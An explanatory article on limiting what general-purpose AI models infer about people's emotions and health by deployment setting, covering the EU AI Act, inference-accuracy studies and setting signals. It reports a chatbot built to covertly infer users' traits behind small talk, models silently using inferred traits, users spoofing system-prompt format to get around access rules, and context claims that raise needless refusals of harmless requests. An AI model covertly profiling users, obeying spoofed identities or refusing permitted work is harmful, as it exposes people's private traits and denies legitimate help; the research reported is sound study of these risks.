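# Restricting what a general-purpose AI model infers about people in specific settings

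## What it means for a model to infer a trait, and to be stopped from doing so

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, draft documents and hold conversations on almost any subject. While doing this, they can often infer traits, which means concluding things about a person that the person has not stated, such as a writer's age or home town, a caller's mood, or an illness. Some traits are sensitive, meaning that exposing them can harm the person. The usual examples are emotion, health, religion, sexuality and political views.

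Whether an inference is welcome depends on where it happens. Suppose a provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, sells the same model to a clinic and to an employer. The clinic uses it as an intake assistant: patients type in why they want an appointment, and a nurse gets a summary. If a patient describes weeks of broken sleep and unanswered calls from friends, the assistant should flag possible depression, even though the patient never used the word. The employer uses the model as a personnel assistant, which handles leave requests and drafts replies for managers. Employees will sometimes type much the same sentences there, and the assistant should not report to a manager that one of them seems depressed. (The European Union's AI Act bans some emotion inference at work outright.)

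The clinic and the employer are both deployers, meaning they use the system under their own authority. The setting consists of the circumstances that decide whether an inference is allowed, namely who uses the system, about whom, and for what purpose. A setting-dependent restriction blocks a trait inference in some settings but not others.

### Forming, stating and acting

It is easy to agree that the personnel assistant should not infer depression and still disagree about what that requires. Take one message from an employee:

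> Sorry, the figures will be late again. I'm up at four most nights and by lunch I can't follow a spreadsheet. Could someone else take the Leeds pitch? I wouldn't be much use in a room full of people.

A user has told an assistant that she sleeps badly but not that she is depressed, and a model can still infer that she may be. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, in which an employee wants help with an email asking for sick leave. They distinguish inference from memory, by which they mean the facts a system has kept from what a user typed. A rule about stored facts would cover the user's poor sleep but not the inference that she may be depressed.

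A restriction on *stating* the inference controls what the model writes. The summary for her manager mentions only the late figures and the request to hand over the pitch. If the manager asks whether she is depressed, the assistant declines to answer. This restriction is the easiest to check because a reviewer can read the output.

A restriction on *acting* on the inference covers everything else the model produces. Suppose the manager later asks for a shortlist of people to lead a new project, and the assistant leaves her off because she seems unwell, giving some other reason or none. This is silent use, in which an inferred trait changes the answer without appearing in it. To prevent it, the assistant must decide whether to include her as it would for a colleague with the same work record and no hint of illness. This is hard to specify because a manager may fairly consider that her figures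 were late, and the sentence that mentions the lateness also contains the hint.

The most thorough restriction is on *forming* the inference. The assistant would have to process the phrase about waking at four without internally representing "probably depressed". If that worked, it would have no inference to state or act on.

In practice, a model can infer a trait without stating it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) built a GPT-4 chatbot whose public task was to be an engaging conversation partner and whose hidden task was to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. In each round, the bot wrote a private note of its guesses and then a friendly public reply. GPT-4 also simulated the users, who were instructed not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the bot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time, though a user would have seen only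 small talk. Ordinary assistants that haven't been told to seek personal information can also reveal sensitive traits. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that three frontier models given a privacy-focused prompt named a sensitive trait in under 1% of cases, but a reader could still infer it in 16 to 25%.

Horiuchi (2026) draws a similar distinction in law. *Governing Mental-State Inference* proposes separate duties for drawing out the material, for producing a claim about someone's mind, and for an institution's use of that claim. Under this proposal the duties are cumulative, so good conduct at a later stage does not excuse a fault at an earlier one. Horiuchi focuses on what organisations do, but an engineer also needs to know what happens between the message and the reply.

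### Weights, activations, fine-tuning and system prompts

A language model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has set. They stay the same whoever is using the model. When a message arrives, the model turns it into numbers and combines these with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each possible next piece of text. The intermediate results, called *activations*, differ for every message. Anything the model infers about the employee above is in the activations, while its general ability to make such inferences is in the weights.

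*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which changes its weights. For example, in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) altered Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, to output a single number instead of text. They then trained it on conversations from 3,111 users of a mental health app who had filled in a depression questionnaire, and later added users whose scores other models had estimated. The resulting model predicts a user's score from a week of chat.

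A *system prompt* is text that the deployer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The employer's might read: "You help staff with leave and scheduling. Never comment on anyone's health." The prompt influences the model's activations without changing its weights.

A model that does not mention depression under the employer's system prompt has the same weights as the one that does in the clinic. A capability here means something a model can do under some prompt or after slight further training, whether or not it does it by default. A capability is latent when it is present but does not show in ordinary answers. The employer's prompt can at most make the inference of depression latent, and someone who can change the prompt can probably restore it.

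### How well models infer traits

Staab and colleagues were also the first to show on a large scale that off-the-shelf models can do this. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, from forums likely to contain personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labelling what they could of eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of and had nine models guess the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best, matching the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It scored highest on sex (97.8%) and lowest on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as using a human reader.

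The clues were often small. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the location is Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. After a commercial tool removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

The 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human readers, who may be wrong, because the labels came from people who read the comments and not from those who wrote them. The figure also doesn't cover emotion or illness, since neither is among the eight attributes.

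Models were much less accurate at inferring psychological traits. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. They used the default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and simply asked the models to rate the text on the Big Five, the standard five dimensions of personality. The models' ratings correlated with the users' own answers at .29 on average, ranging from .22 to .33 across the traits. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 is none.) The square of .29 is about .08, so the ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation between people.

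Peters and Matz set a harder test than the one behind the 85.5% figure, so their result is better than it looks beside that number. They compared the models' inferences with people's own reports of their personality, which is a matter of degree, unlike a fact such as a home town. For 68 of the users, they also had ratings from Facebook friends, which correlated with the self-reports at about .30. The models did roughly as well as a friend filling in a short questionnaire.

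Later work suggests that the material a model works from matters at least as much as the model. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, again used Facebook posts and found correlations between .18 and .31. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used transcripts of 555 interviews about recent events in people's lives and found no correlation above .27. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) found higher correlations, between .38 and .58, when a model could hold a guided conversation and follow up on vague answers.

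Depression is easier to detect, at least where people are talking about how they feel. Tieleman and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 422 users it had not seen, and its predictions correlated with the questionnaire at .67. Given one user above the usual clinical threshold and one below it, the model scored the user above it higher 88% of the time. The team works for the app's maker, though, and people who open a mental health app tend to describe their symptoms at length. Models without such training can also detect depression. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), five general-purpose models used participants' written answers to judge whether each participant had a depression diagnosis, with accuracies from 77% to 86%.

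An employer has less detailed material, though possibly years of it, and even limited material can reveal a lot. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash only the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. The model inferred party preference, employment status and education at least as well as human judges did, at 1/223 of the cost.

### Two kinds of harm

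Horiuchi argues that both wrong and right inferences can cause harm, so there can be a case for restricting a model even when some of its guesses are barely better than chance. On the "error pathway", an institution relies on a wrong inference. On the "success pathway", a correct inference exposes a secret or shows someone where a person is vulnerable. Better models reduce the first problem but increase the second.

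The depression model shows how errors pile up when an inference is used outside its original setting. In the test group, 29 users had minimal symptoms, and the model placed 28 of them in too severe a band. It was trained on people seeking help, over 80% of whom scored above the threshold, and it correctly flagged 92% of people above the threshold and cleared 64% of those below it. At those rates, in a workforce of 1,000 with 100 people above the threshold, the model would flag 92 of them and 324 of the other 900, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong. A nurse can identify the wrong flags by asking a few questions, which a manager who reads "possible depression" beside a name probably won't do.

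Errors also differ between groups. Peters and Matz found larger errors for men on several traits. Tieleman and colleagues cite an earlier model, trained on White users' Facebook posts, whose predictions of depression correlated at .39 with White users' scores and .13 with Black users' scores. Repeating an inference does not reveal that it is wrong. The models in Zhu and colleagues' study gave much the same ratings from run to run, but the ratings were mostly wrong.

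A correct inference causes a different kind of harm, which more testing does not fix. If the employee is depressed, her manager now knows something she chose not to say, and she could have done little to prevent it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 American adults which attributes a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did little better than chance. When participants tried to rewrite the texts to block the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time.

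People seem to feel both harms. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Participants were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was true and they wanted it hidden. They also minded advertisers and outside apps using the inferences more than the provider using them, which gives some support to restrictions that depend on the setting.

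### No clean edge

Reading emotion is part of ordinary conversation, which complicates the obvious engineering response of removing a model's ability to infer it, or switching that ability off for the employer. In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) sent 54 invented messages about everyday difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no system prompt. Some messages were plain venting and others were practical requests with some background. Of the 162 replies, 89.5% acknowledged or validated the user's experience and 32.1% named an emotion that the user had not, although none of the messages included a request for an assessment.

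The evidence of emotion is just as hard to isolate in the input. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, collected 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 people, who also reported how they felt at the time. Predictions for new speakers correlated with those reports at .37 for contentment and .24 for sadness, and most of the signal came from what people said, with little from pitch or rhythm. The researchers then masked explicit emotion words such as "happy" and "angry". Correlations for the predictions that used a language model's numerical representation of the text fell by only .02 to .04. Participants had been asked to talk about their thoughts and feelings, so office email may contain less evidence of emotion. Still, filtering out emotion words would have removed very little of the signal, and the employee's message about spreadsheets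 contains no such words.

Requests for an inference are also hard to spot. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me!*, point out that these prompts look harmless, so they don't trigger refusals as a request for bomb-making instructions would. They add that a provider cannot weaken the reasoning behind the inference without making the model less useful. An AI personnel assistant, for example, has to tell a furious complaint from a routine one and respond tactfully to a request for bereavement leave. It could do neither if the provider removed everything in the model that responds to distress. Blocking only the word "depression" would not be enough, because the assistant could still infer the condition and leave someone off a shortlist because of it.

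## Writing the rule: which traits, about whom, in which settings

"The assistant must not read employees' emotions" is too vague to train or test a model against, though most people would accept it. It leaves unclear whether fatigue counts as an emotion, whether a job applicant counts as an employee, and whether the assistant may notice that someone is upset if all it does is reply more kindly. A usable rule settles these points in advance, clearly enough that two reviewers reading the same exchange would agree on whether the model broke it.

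One starting point is Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system to infer a person's emotions in a workplace or educational institution, except for medical or safety reasons. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the ban, and they include many short examples, each marked as inside or outside the ban, that could almost serve as a labelled test set.

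### Which traits, and about whom

The European Commission reads "emotion" broadly, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement, and anger still counts if a company calls it an "attitude". Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count. Software can register that a newsreader is smiling or that a voice is raised without inferring an emotion, but it does infer one if it concludes that the person is happy or angry.

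The line between observing and concluding carries over well to text. An assistant that repeats an employee's remark about waking at four has inferred nothing, while one that adds "probably depressed" has. (Whether it should pass the remark on to her manager is a question of confidentiality, and needs a rule of its own.)

Depression fits poorly into the legal category of emotion recognition. In one example, the European Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but elsewhere it says that a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work remains banned. Treating depression as partly an emotional state might reconcile the two statements, but a model should not have to work that out, so the rule should name "emotion, mood or mental-health condition".

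The ban covers contractors, trainees, volunteers, the self-employed and job applicants as well as employees. In education, it covers students of any age and applicants. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its agents' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking callers' anger, for example to help agents cope. The same software may therefore assess the caller but not the agent on a single call, and a rule against all emotion inference in call centres would be too broad.

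The European Commission would let a call centre use emotion recognition to train its agents, provided that the results never reach human resources and cannot affect appraisal or promotion. It would also let a drama school use it in role-play, provided that the results do not affect grades. In both cases the system may infer the trainee's emotions and tell the trainee the result, but nobody may use it against them. A rule therefore needs to specify who may see an inference and what consequences it may have, along with the trait, the person and the setting.

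### Written text and the biometric definition

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not specify what kind of data the emotion is inferred from. The definition of "emotion recognition system" in Article 3(39) covers only systems that use biometric data, which is personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This data can come from faces, voices, gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm. The European Commission argues that the ban should match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, so it applies the same biometric limit to the ban. On that reading, the ban does not cover emotions inferred from the content of written text.

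Article 5(1)(f) does not apply if the personnel assistant, a language model, concludes from an employee's words that she is depressed, but the employer would be breaking the law if the assistant reached the same conclusion from the rhythm of her typing.

A company might record its staff's calls, transcribe them and give a model only the transcripts. The Commission does not discuss this case, but a transcript looks more like written text than like a voice, so the ban might not apply. The company might still get most of the emotional information the ban was meant to keep from it, since most of the emotional signal in Koch and colleagues' recordings was in the words.

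Other laws still apply to text. Horiuchi notes that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a score inferred from someone's writing may count as personal data and as profiling. A score that reveals something about health may get the stronger protection given to special categories of data. The regulation's rule on solely automated decisions may also apply, depending on how the employer organises the decision. Member states can also pass laws that give workers more protection than the AI Act does.

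The narrow reading is also a risky basis for a restriction, because the ban's wording has no biometric limit and the Court of Justice could reject the Commission's interpretation. A provider whose model had been trained to restrict inferences from biometric data but not from text would then have to retrain it.

### The medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission wants both exceptions read narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions can qualify, but monitoring stress, motivation or job satisfaction does not, even if the employer means well. Screening staff for burnout does not qualify either.

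Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not count. An employer may measure workers' anxiety only where a stressed worker would pose a specific danger, such as around heavy machinery or hazardous chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to judge the worker's performance.

Fatigue monitoring for drivers and pilots doesn't need the exception, because fatigue is not an emotion under the Act. The exception's limit on reusing data therefore doesn't cover fatigue monitors, and any such limit would have to come from data-protection or employment law, or from the rule that the builder writes. If the same camera starts to infer that a driver is angry, the ban applies and the employer has to justify the inference on safety grounds.

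An employer relying on either exception must also show that the system is strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it runs and on whom it covers, and that no less intrusive method would do. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion beforehand as one safeguard. A model cannot check any of this from a conversation. If a manager types "I need this for safety reasons", the model has no way to know whether anyone considered an alternative or whether the expert opinion exists. The exception should therefore be switched on by a named person when the employer sets the system up, and no message in the chat should be able to create one. (How a system learns its setting is the subject of the next section.)

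A clinic assessing its patients doesn't need an exception to a workplace ban, because the patients are not at work there. The European Commission also considers a practitioner's use of emotion recognition during an examination out of scope. Medical-device law may apply if the system supports diagnosis. If the system uses biometric data, it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which brings separate duties such as ensuring data quality and human oversight.

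### What the provider and the deployer each owe

The ban applies to both providers and deployers, although usually only the deployer knows the setting. The European Commission addresses this problem in paragraphs 39 to 41 of its guidelines. In paragraph 39, it says that the Act's bans apply to both general-purpose and specialised systems, and that each party should take the measures it is best placed to take.

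Under paragraph 40, deployers should not use a system in a banned way or bypass the provider's safeguards. Providers should not market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. Providers should also take "effective and verifiable measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. They should exclude banned uses in their contracts and tell deployers what human oversight the system needs.

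In paragraph 41, the European Commission withdraws much of paragraph 40's apparent demand for a setting-dependent restriction that an outsider could check. Where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, it accepts that providers may have few technical options and will rely mainly on instructions, information and restrictions on use. Its example is a general-purpose system that can infer emotions. The provider may not know where a customer will use that function, or whether a medical or safety exception applies. It may exclude the banned use in its terms and explain the limits in its instructions. The Commission expects the provider to act if it learns that a particular deployer is misusing the system, whether from a complaint or, if it runs the system on its own platform, from its own checks. But the provider should not monitor its customers' activities in general.

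A footnote suggests that the rule can apply to someone placing a system on the market simply because the technology "is capable of inferring emotions". Read literally, that would cover almost any general-purpose model that accepts voice or images. This reading is probably not intended, because the example in paragraph 41 makes sense only if providers may sell such models, but a cautious lawyer would notice it.

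The provider's minimum duties are fairly light. It must include a clause in the contract, give clear instructions, and respond to misuse it knows about. The deployer must make the decisions that depend on knowing the setting: whether the person concerned is a worker, whether an exception holds, and who may see the result. But the word "feasible" allows the provider's duties to grow. Once one company sells a model with a workplace restriction that demonstrably works, its competitors will find it harder to argue that nothing beyond a contract clause is feasible. The later section "Verifying the restriction as a whole" discusses what evidence would count as verification.

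In the meantime, much depends on the provider's usage policy, so anyone judging a restriction should read it closely. A clause that only copies Article 5(1)(f) is probably just as unclear about whether it covers inferences from text. A clause that allows "medical or safety" uses without specifying who decides what qualifies leaves that decision to the customer. Either clause instructs the deployer but does not change what the model will do when a manager asks it about someone's mood.

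### Should the source of the data matter?

In the August 2026 proposal on mental-state inference, Horiuchi argues that a rule should not depend on where the data came from. Horiuchi compares two cases in which an employer receives a score that classifies an applicant as emotionally unstable. In one, the score comes from neural signals recorded by a wearable device, and in the other, it comes from the applicant's writing and old posts. Everything else is the same, including the accuracy, the recipient, the decision and how long the employer keeps the score. A law about neural data would protect the applicant only in the first case, and a company could avoid the law by changing its source.

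Instead of the source, Horiuchi proposes a trigger with several conditions, all of which must be met. Technology must produce or materially shape a representation, such as a score, label, profile or alert. Someone must present or use it as evidence of how a person thinks, feels or is disposed. It must also be possible to link the representation to an identifiable person. The trigger still applies to a score called "engagement" or "risk" if people use it as a judgement about someone's mind. A general ability to make such inferences does not meet the conditions. A spelling assistant, for example, is not covered until somebody turns its record of a user's typing into a depression profile.

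Once a practice falls within the proposal's scope, its consequences determine how strict the duties are. Horiuchi classes mental health as a core attribute. If the personnel assistant infers depression without the employee's knowledge, and the employer uses the inference in a major decision about her job, the practice is presumptively prohibited. If the employer discloses the inference and she can refuse without serious loss, the practice is permitted under the strictest tier, which requires validation for that specific use, independent review and a way for her to contest the result. These rules apply even though the assistant made the inference from text.

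The case for source-based rules is stronger than this example suggests. Horiuchi concedes that they are clear, because a regulator can identify a device that measures the nervous system far more easily than it can identify a "mental attribution". California's neural-data law, for instance, expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. Neural measurement can also be invasive and hard to avoid, and some devices use their readings to intervene directly on the body, which a text classifier does not do. Making "mental-state inference" a legal category could also lead institutions to treat shaky guesses as facts about people's minds. Horiuchi responds by keeping source as an aggravating factor that adds duties, and by stating that an inference isn't valid just because the rule covers it.

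Engineers also have reason to like source-based rules, which can be simple to implement and verify. An employer can comply with a ban on inferring emotion from voices by not connecting a microphone, and an inspector can confirm that in minutes. But a personnel assistant has to read messages to be useful, so a rule that covers text has to restrict what the model does with them, which is much harder to check.

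Horiuchi gives more weight to the objection that the law should regulate harmful acts and leave inferences alone. If an employer is forbidden to pass someone over because of suspected depression, it seems to matter little how the suspicion arose. Horiuchi agrees that such rules should come first wherever the harmful act can be defined directly. But they don't cover the period before the act, when a score may already be circulating and the person cannot correct it because she doesn't know it exists.

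A model may use an inference silently, for example by leaving someone off a shortlist without explanation. Such cases are hard for both approaches because there may be no score, label or profile to find. Horiuchi's proposal may cover them, since its trigger includes an "adaptive state" and its duties on use apply even if nobody keeps an output. But it excludes ordinary next-word prediction that attaches no mental meaning to a person, and in a language model this is hard to separate from prediction that does. A rule about acts is simpler here, because a tester can check whether the shortlist changed without first deciding what the model inferred.

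On balance, the argument against defining the restriction by data source is convincing for language models, because text is their main input and a biometric rule would not cover most of their inferences. It makes sense to define the restriction by trait, person and consequence, and also to disconnect any voice or video channel that the job doesn't require. Horiuchi acknowledges that the tiers are untested, so a builder should use the questions without treating the answers as thresholds.

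### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 5(1)(f) and the definition in Article 3(39) unchanged, so the workplace ban on emotion recognition remains, as does the doubt about whether the definition covers text. The high-risk duties for emotion recognition outside the ban now start on 2 December 2027. WSGR, a law firm, notes that the delay does not affect the Act's transparency duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026.

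The regulation also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, do not concern emotion, but unlike the workplace ban they include a test for when a provider is at fault. A provider is responsible if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list measures such as refusal training, output controls, content filters and abuse detection. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the result or make it sufficiently unlikely. The legislators add that the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability.

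None of this binds a provider whose model can infer emotions at work, but it is the Act's most concrete description of a good safeguard and would be easy to apply to such a model. The provider would not have to show that the capability was gone, only that the model does not assess workers' moods when the deployer uses it as sold and that simply rewording a request does not get around the restriction.

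The amendment also changed who enforces the Act. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising a company that develops both a model and the system built on it. The office can order access to a system and explanations of it, and can bring in outside experts. National authorities still supervise employers that only use the system, and software firms that build a personnel tool on another company's model. A single complaint about a workplace assistant could therefore involve two authorities, with the AI Office examining the model's maker and a national authority examining the employer.

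Enforcement has been slow to start. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, a trade-press article, names the Workplace Relations Commission as the enforcer of the workplace ban in Ireland and the data-protection authority CNIL in France. Its author still expected the first major case later in 2026.

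Denmark has gone further than most. Its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. Article 5 bans several practices, so the inspections may not have concerned emotion inference. There seems to be no published decision yet on inferring workers' emotions, so the Commission's examples are the best guide to how an authority would decide.

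### From the demand to the rule

For the personnel assistant, the demand at the start of this section might become:

> The assistant may use signs of distress in a worker's message only to choose the tone of its reply to that worker. It does not name an emotion, mood or mental-health condition that the worker has not stated. Signs of distress do not affect its summaries, rankings or recommendations about a worker. "Worker" includes applicants, trainees and contractors. The only exception is a danger to life, when the assistant follows the emergency procedure set at deployment.

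The first sentence concedes that the model may form the inference. A complete ban would be simpler, but almost any tactful reply would break it, and no reviewer could detect a breach by reading the output. The concession applies only to text, because the law bans the inference itself when it is drawn from voice or video. The employer should therefore leave those channels out.

Each of the other sentences can be tested separately. A tester can give the assistant two versions of a message, one with the remark about sleep and one without, and compare the shortlists. The tester should then give the version with the remark to the clinic's assistant, which should flag possible depression. A model that doesn't flag it in either setting has failed, because the clinic's rule allows that inference.

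If the employee's message mentions suicide, she has stated the most important fact herself, and the assistant only has to infer how immediate the danger is. On the Commission's reading, the ban does not prevent it from inferring this from text. With voice, the safety exception might not help, because it covers systems intended for safety and a personnel assistant is not one. In either case, the assistant should follow the narrow approach to exceptions and do only what protects her life. It should not start screening other people's messages because of hers.

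Someone who asks about their own mood is at the other extreme. The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to purely personal use, and the European Commission gives the example of an autistic person using an emotion recognition system privately. The provider still has its own duties. Horiuchi puts voluntary reflection on one's mood in the lowest tier, as long as the data is processed locally, soon deleted and not shared. If the same person asks through an employer's assistant, the employer may be able to read the logs, so the safer rule is to decline and suggest a service the employer does not control.

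The table follows the Commission's examples where they settle a case. The other entries are proposals, and several are stricter than the ban.

| Case | What the system may infer | What it may state, and to whom | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personnel assistant:** an employee writes about poor sleep and late work | Signs of distress, only to set the tone of its reply | To the manager, the late figures and the request for cover. No unstated condition to anyone. | A decision on the request itself. No effect on shortlists, appraisal or pay. |
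| **Tutor** that a school requires students to use | What the student has misunderstood. No emotion or level of interest from voice, face or typing. | Mistakes and gaps in knowledge, to the student and the teacher | A different explanation or exercise. No record of mood and no effect of mood on grades. |
| **Clinic** intake assistant | Possible depression, or another condition relevant to the patient's care | To the nurse or doctor, as a possibility, with the sentences that suggest it | Follow-up questions and, once a nurse has checked, an earlier appointment. Nothing goes to an employer or insurer. |
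| **Driver-fatigue monitor** | Fatigue. Anger or stress only if the employer has shown a specific danger and no milder method works. | To the driver, immediately | An alert and a suggested break. No use in performance reviews. |
| **Employee who mentions suicide** to the personnel assistant | Whether there is an immediate danger to life | To the employee, concern and where to find help. To the emergency contact set at deployment, only if the danger seems immediate. | The emergency procedure. No entry in the personnel file and no screening of colleagues. |
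| **User asking about their own mood** on a personal account | Mood, from what the user has chosen to share for that purpose | To the user alone, as a tentative reading | Whatever the user decides. No advertising, lasting profile or transfer to others. |

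## Telling the model which setting it is in

To apply the rules in the table above, the system has to identify its setting, but it may receive identical messages at a clinic and at an employer. It therefore needs a setting signal, which is the information it uses to determine its setting. A restriction that depends on the setting can't be more reliable than this signal.

Sometimes nothing in the conversation could show which setting the model is in. The European Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that uses emotion recognition. A student may use it privately, but the ban applies if a school requires its students to use it, even though the exercises are the same.

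### Four kinds of signal

A provider can give each setting its own endpoint, the network address to which a customer's software sends requests. Alternatively, the serving system (the software that passes requests to the model) can attach authenticated metadata, meaning fields such as "workplace" or "manager" that come from a verified login and that users cannot edit. The deployer can also describe the setting in the system prompt, or the model can guess it from the conversation.

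| Signal | Who controls it | How it can be wrong or false | What it costs the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate endpoint or model** | The provider, which decides who gets access | A customer uses clinic access for personnel work, or an access key leaks | A contract and checks for each setting, and separate testing after every update |
| **Authenticated metadata** | The deployer's administrators and whoever runs the serving system | Roles go out of date, or someone with a genuine role has an improper purpose | Connecting the model to the login system and keeping roles current |
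| **Statement in the system prompt** | The deployer | The statement is false, vague or missing, or a user imitates it | Very little to write, but possibly more refusals |
| **The model's own guess** | Nobody directly, though users influence it by what they write | The conversation is ambiguous, or the user hides or invents context | No set-up, but errors in both directions and a way to correct them |

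A separate endpoint is the hardest signal to tamper with, because no message can change it. But it identifies the customer, not the purpose. A hospital is both a clinic and an employer, and a manager there could paste a nurse's email into the intake assistant. Two separate models are manageable, but a company with dozens of roles would need dozens of models or add-ons, which would be expensive.

Metadata sent with each request can specify who is asking and about whom. The serving system can act on it in ordinary code, for example by blocking the request or switching off some of the model's parameters. It can also pass the metadata to the model as text and rely on the model to follow it. The login then protects the metadata only until it enters the prompt, where a user's message may contain text that looks just like it.

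A system prompt is easy to write, and models generally give it priority. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* states that the developer's message should take precedence when it conflicts with the user's. This priority helps when an employee falsely types "this is a clinic", but not when the employer puts the same sentence in the system prompt. The deployer, who writes the system prompt, may have the strongest motive to misstate the setting.

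### Stated settings can backfire

Telling a model its setting can make its responses worse, even when the statement is true. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added a sentence of context, such as "I'm working on a lab assignment", to acceptable and risky cybersecurity requests. The results barely changed for three of the five models. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without context, but between 20.8% and 50.6% with it, depending on the wording. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of acceptable requests it answered correctly fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%.

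Small models can react more strongly. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, gave four models harmless requests that sounded alarming, with and without a claim to work for a national supreme court or as a defence lawyer. The claims substantially increased refusals in three of the models. The effect also depended on language. The supreme-court claim raised Apertus 8B's refusals of requests about violence from 3 to 64 out of 200 in French, but only from 1 to 2 in German.

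Both studies put the claim in the user's message, so a system prompt might work better. Neither study examined trait inference. Still, a clinic's truthful description of itself could make its assistant less willing to discuss depression, so the clinic should test the exact wording in every language it uses.

### Access rules in a personnel assistant

Research on telling models their setting has mostly dealt with access to company information. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) describes models fine-tuned to answer or refuse requests according to the user's role, which a script put before each request. On one dataset, models that answered directly granted 24% to 34% of unauthorised requests and denied 17% to 23% of authorised ones. The test was demanding, since it included corrupted role labels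 and the researchers had assigned permissions by grouping similar questions, but a correct label does not guarantee correct behaviour.

A January 2026 study examined a personnel assistant more directly. It used a test from *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025), which is set in an invented company. The assistant's prompt contains the access rules and the records of six employees, with details such as salary, age and marital status. Employees may see their own data, supervisors may see their staff's, and the personnel department may see everyone's. Only some requests are legitimate. In the "lying" requests, a user imitates the format of the system prompt, gives another employee's name and asks for "my" salary.

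Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3, an open model, on 30,897 correct answers from the earlier work. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. They then asked each model 10,500 questions about a new set of invented employees. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved more:

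| Measure for Qwen3-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 55.3% | 77.0% |
| Legitimate requests handled correctly | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Unauthorised requests correctly refused | 14.5% | 56.7% |
| "Lying" requests correctly refused | 0.9% | 33.9% |
| Supervisors' requests handled correctly | 92.4% | 88.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a general reasoning test | 76.9% | 67.6% |

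The adapter made the model much better at following the rules, but the model still failed to give the correct refusal to about two-thirds of the false identity claims. The adapter also made the model worse at general reasoning, so Fazlija and colleagues suggest enabling the adapter only in guarded contexts. That would limit the damage, but the deployer would need a reliable signal for when to enable it.

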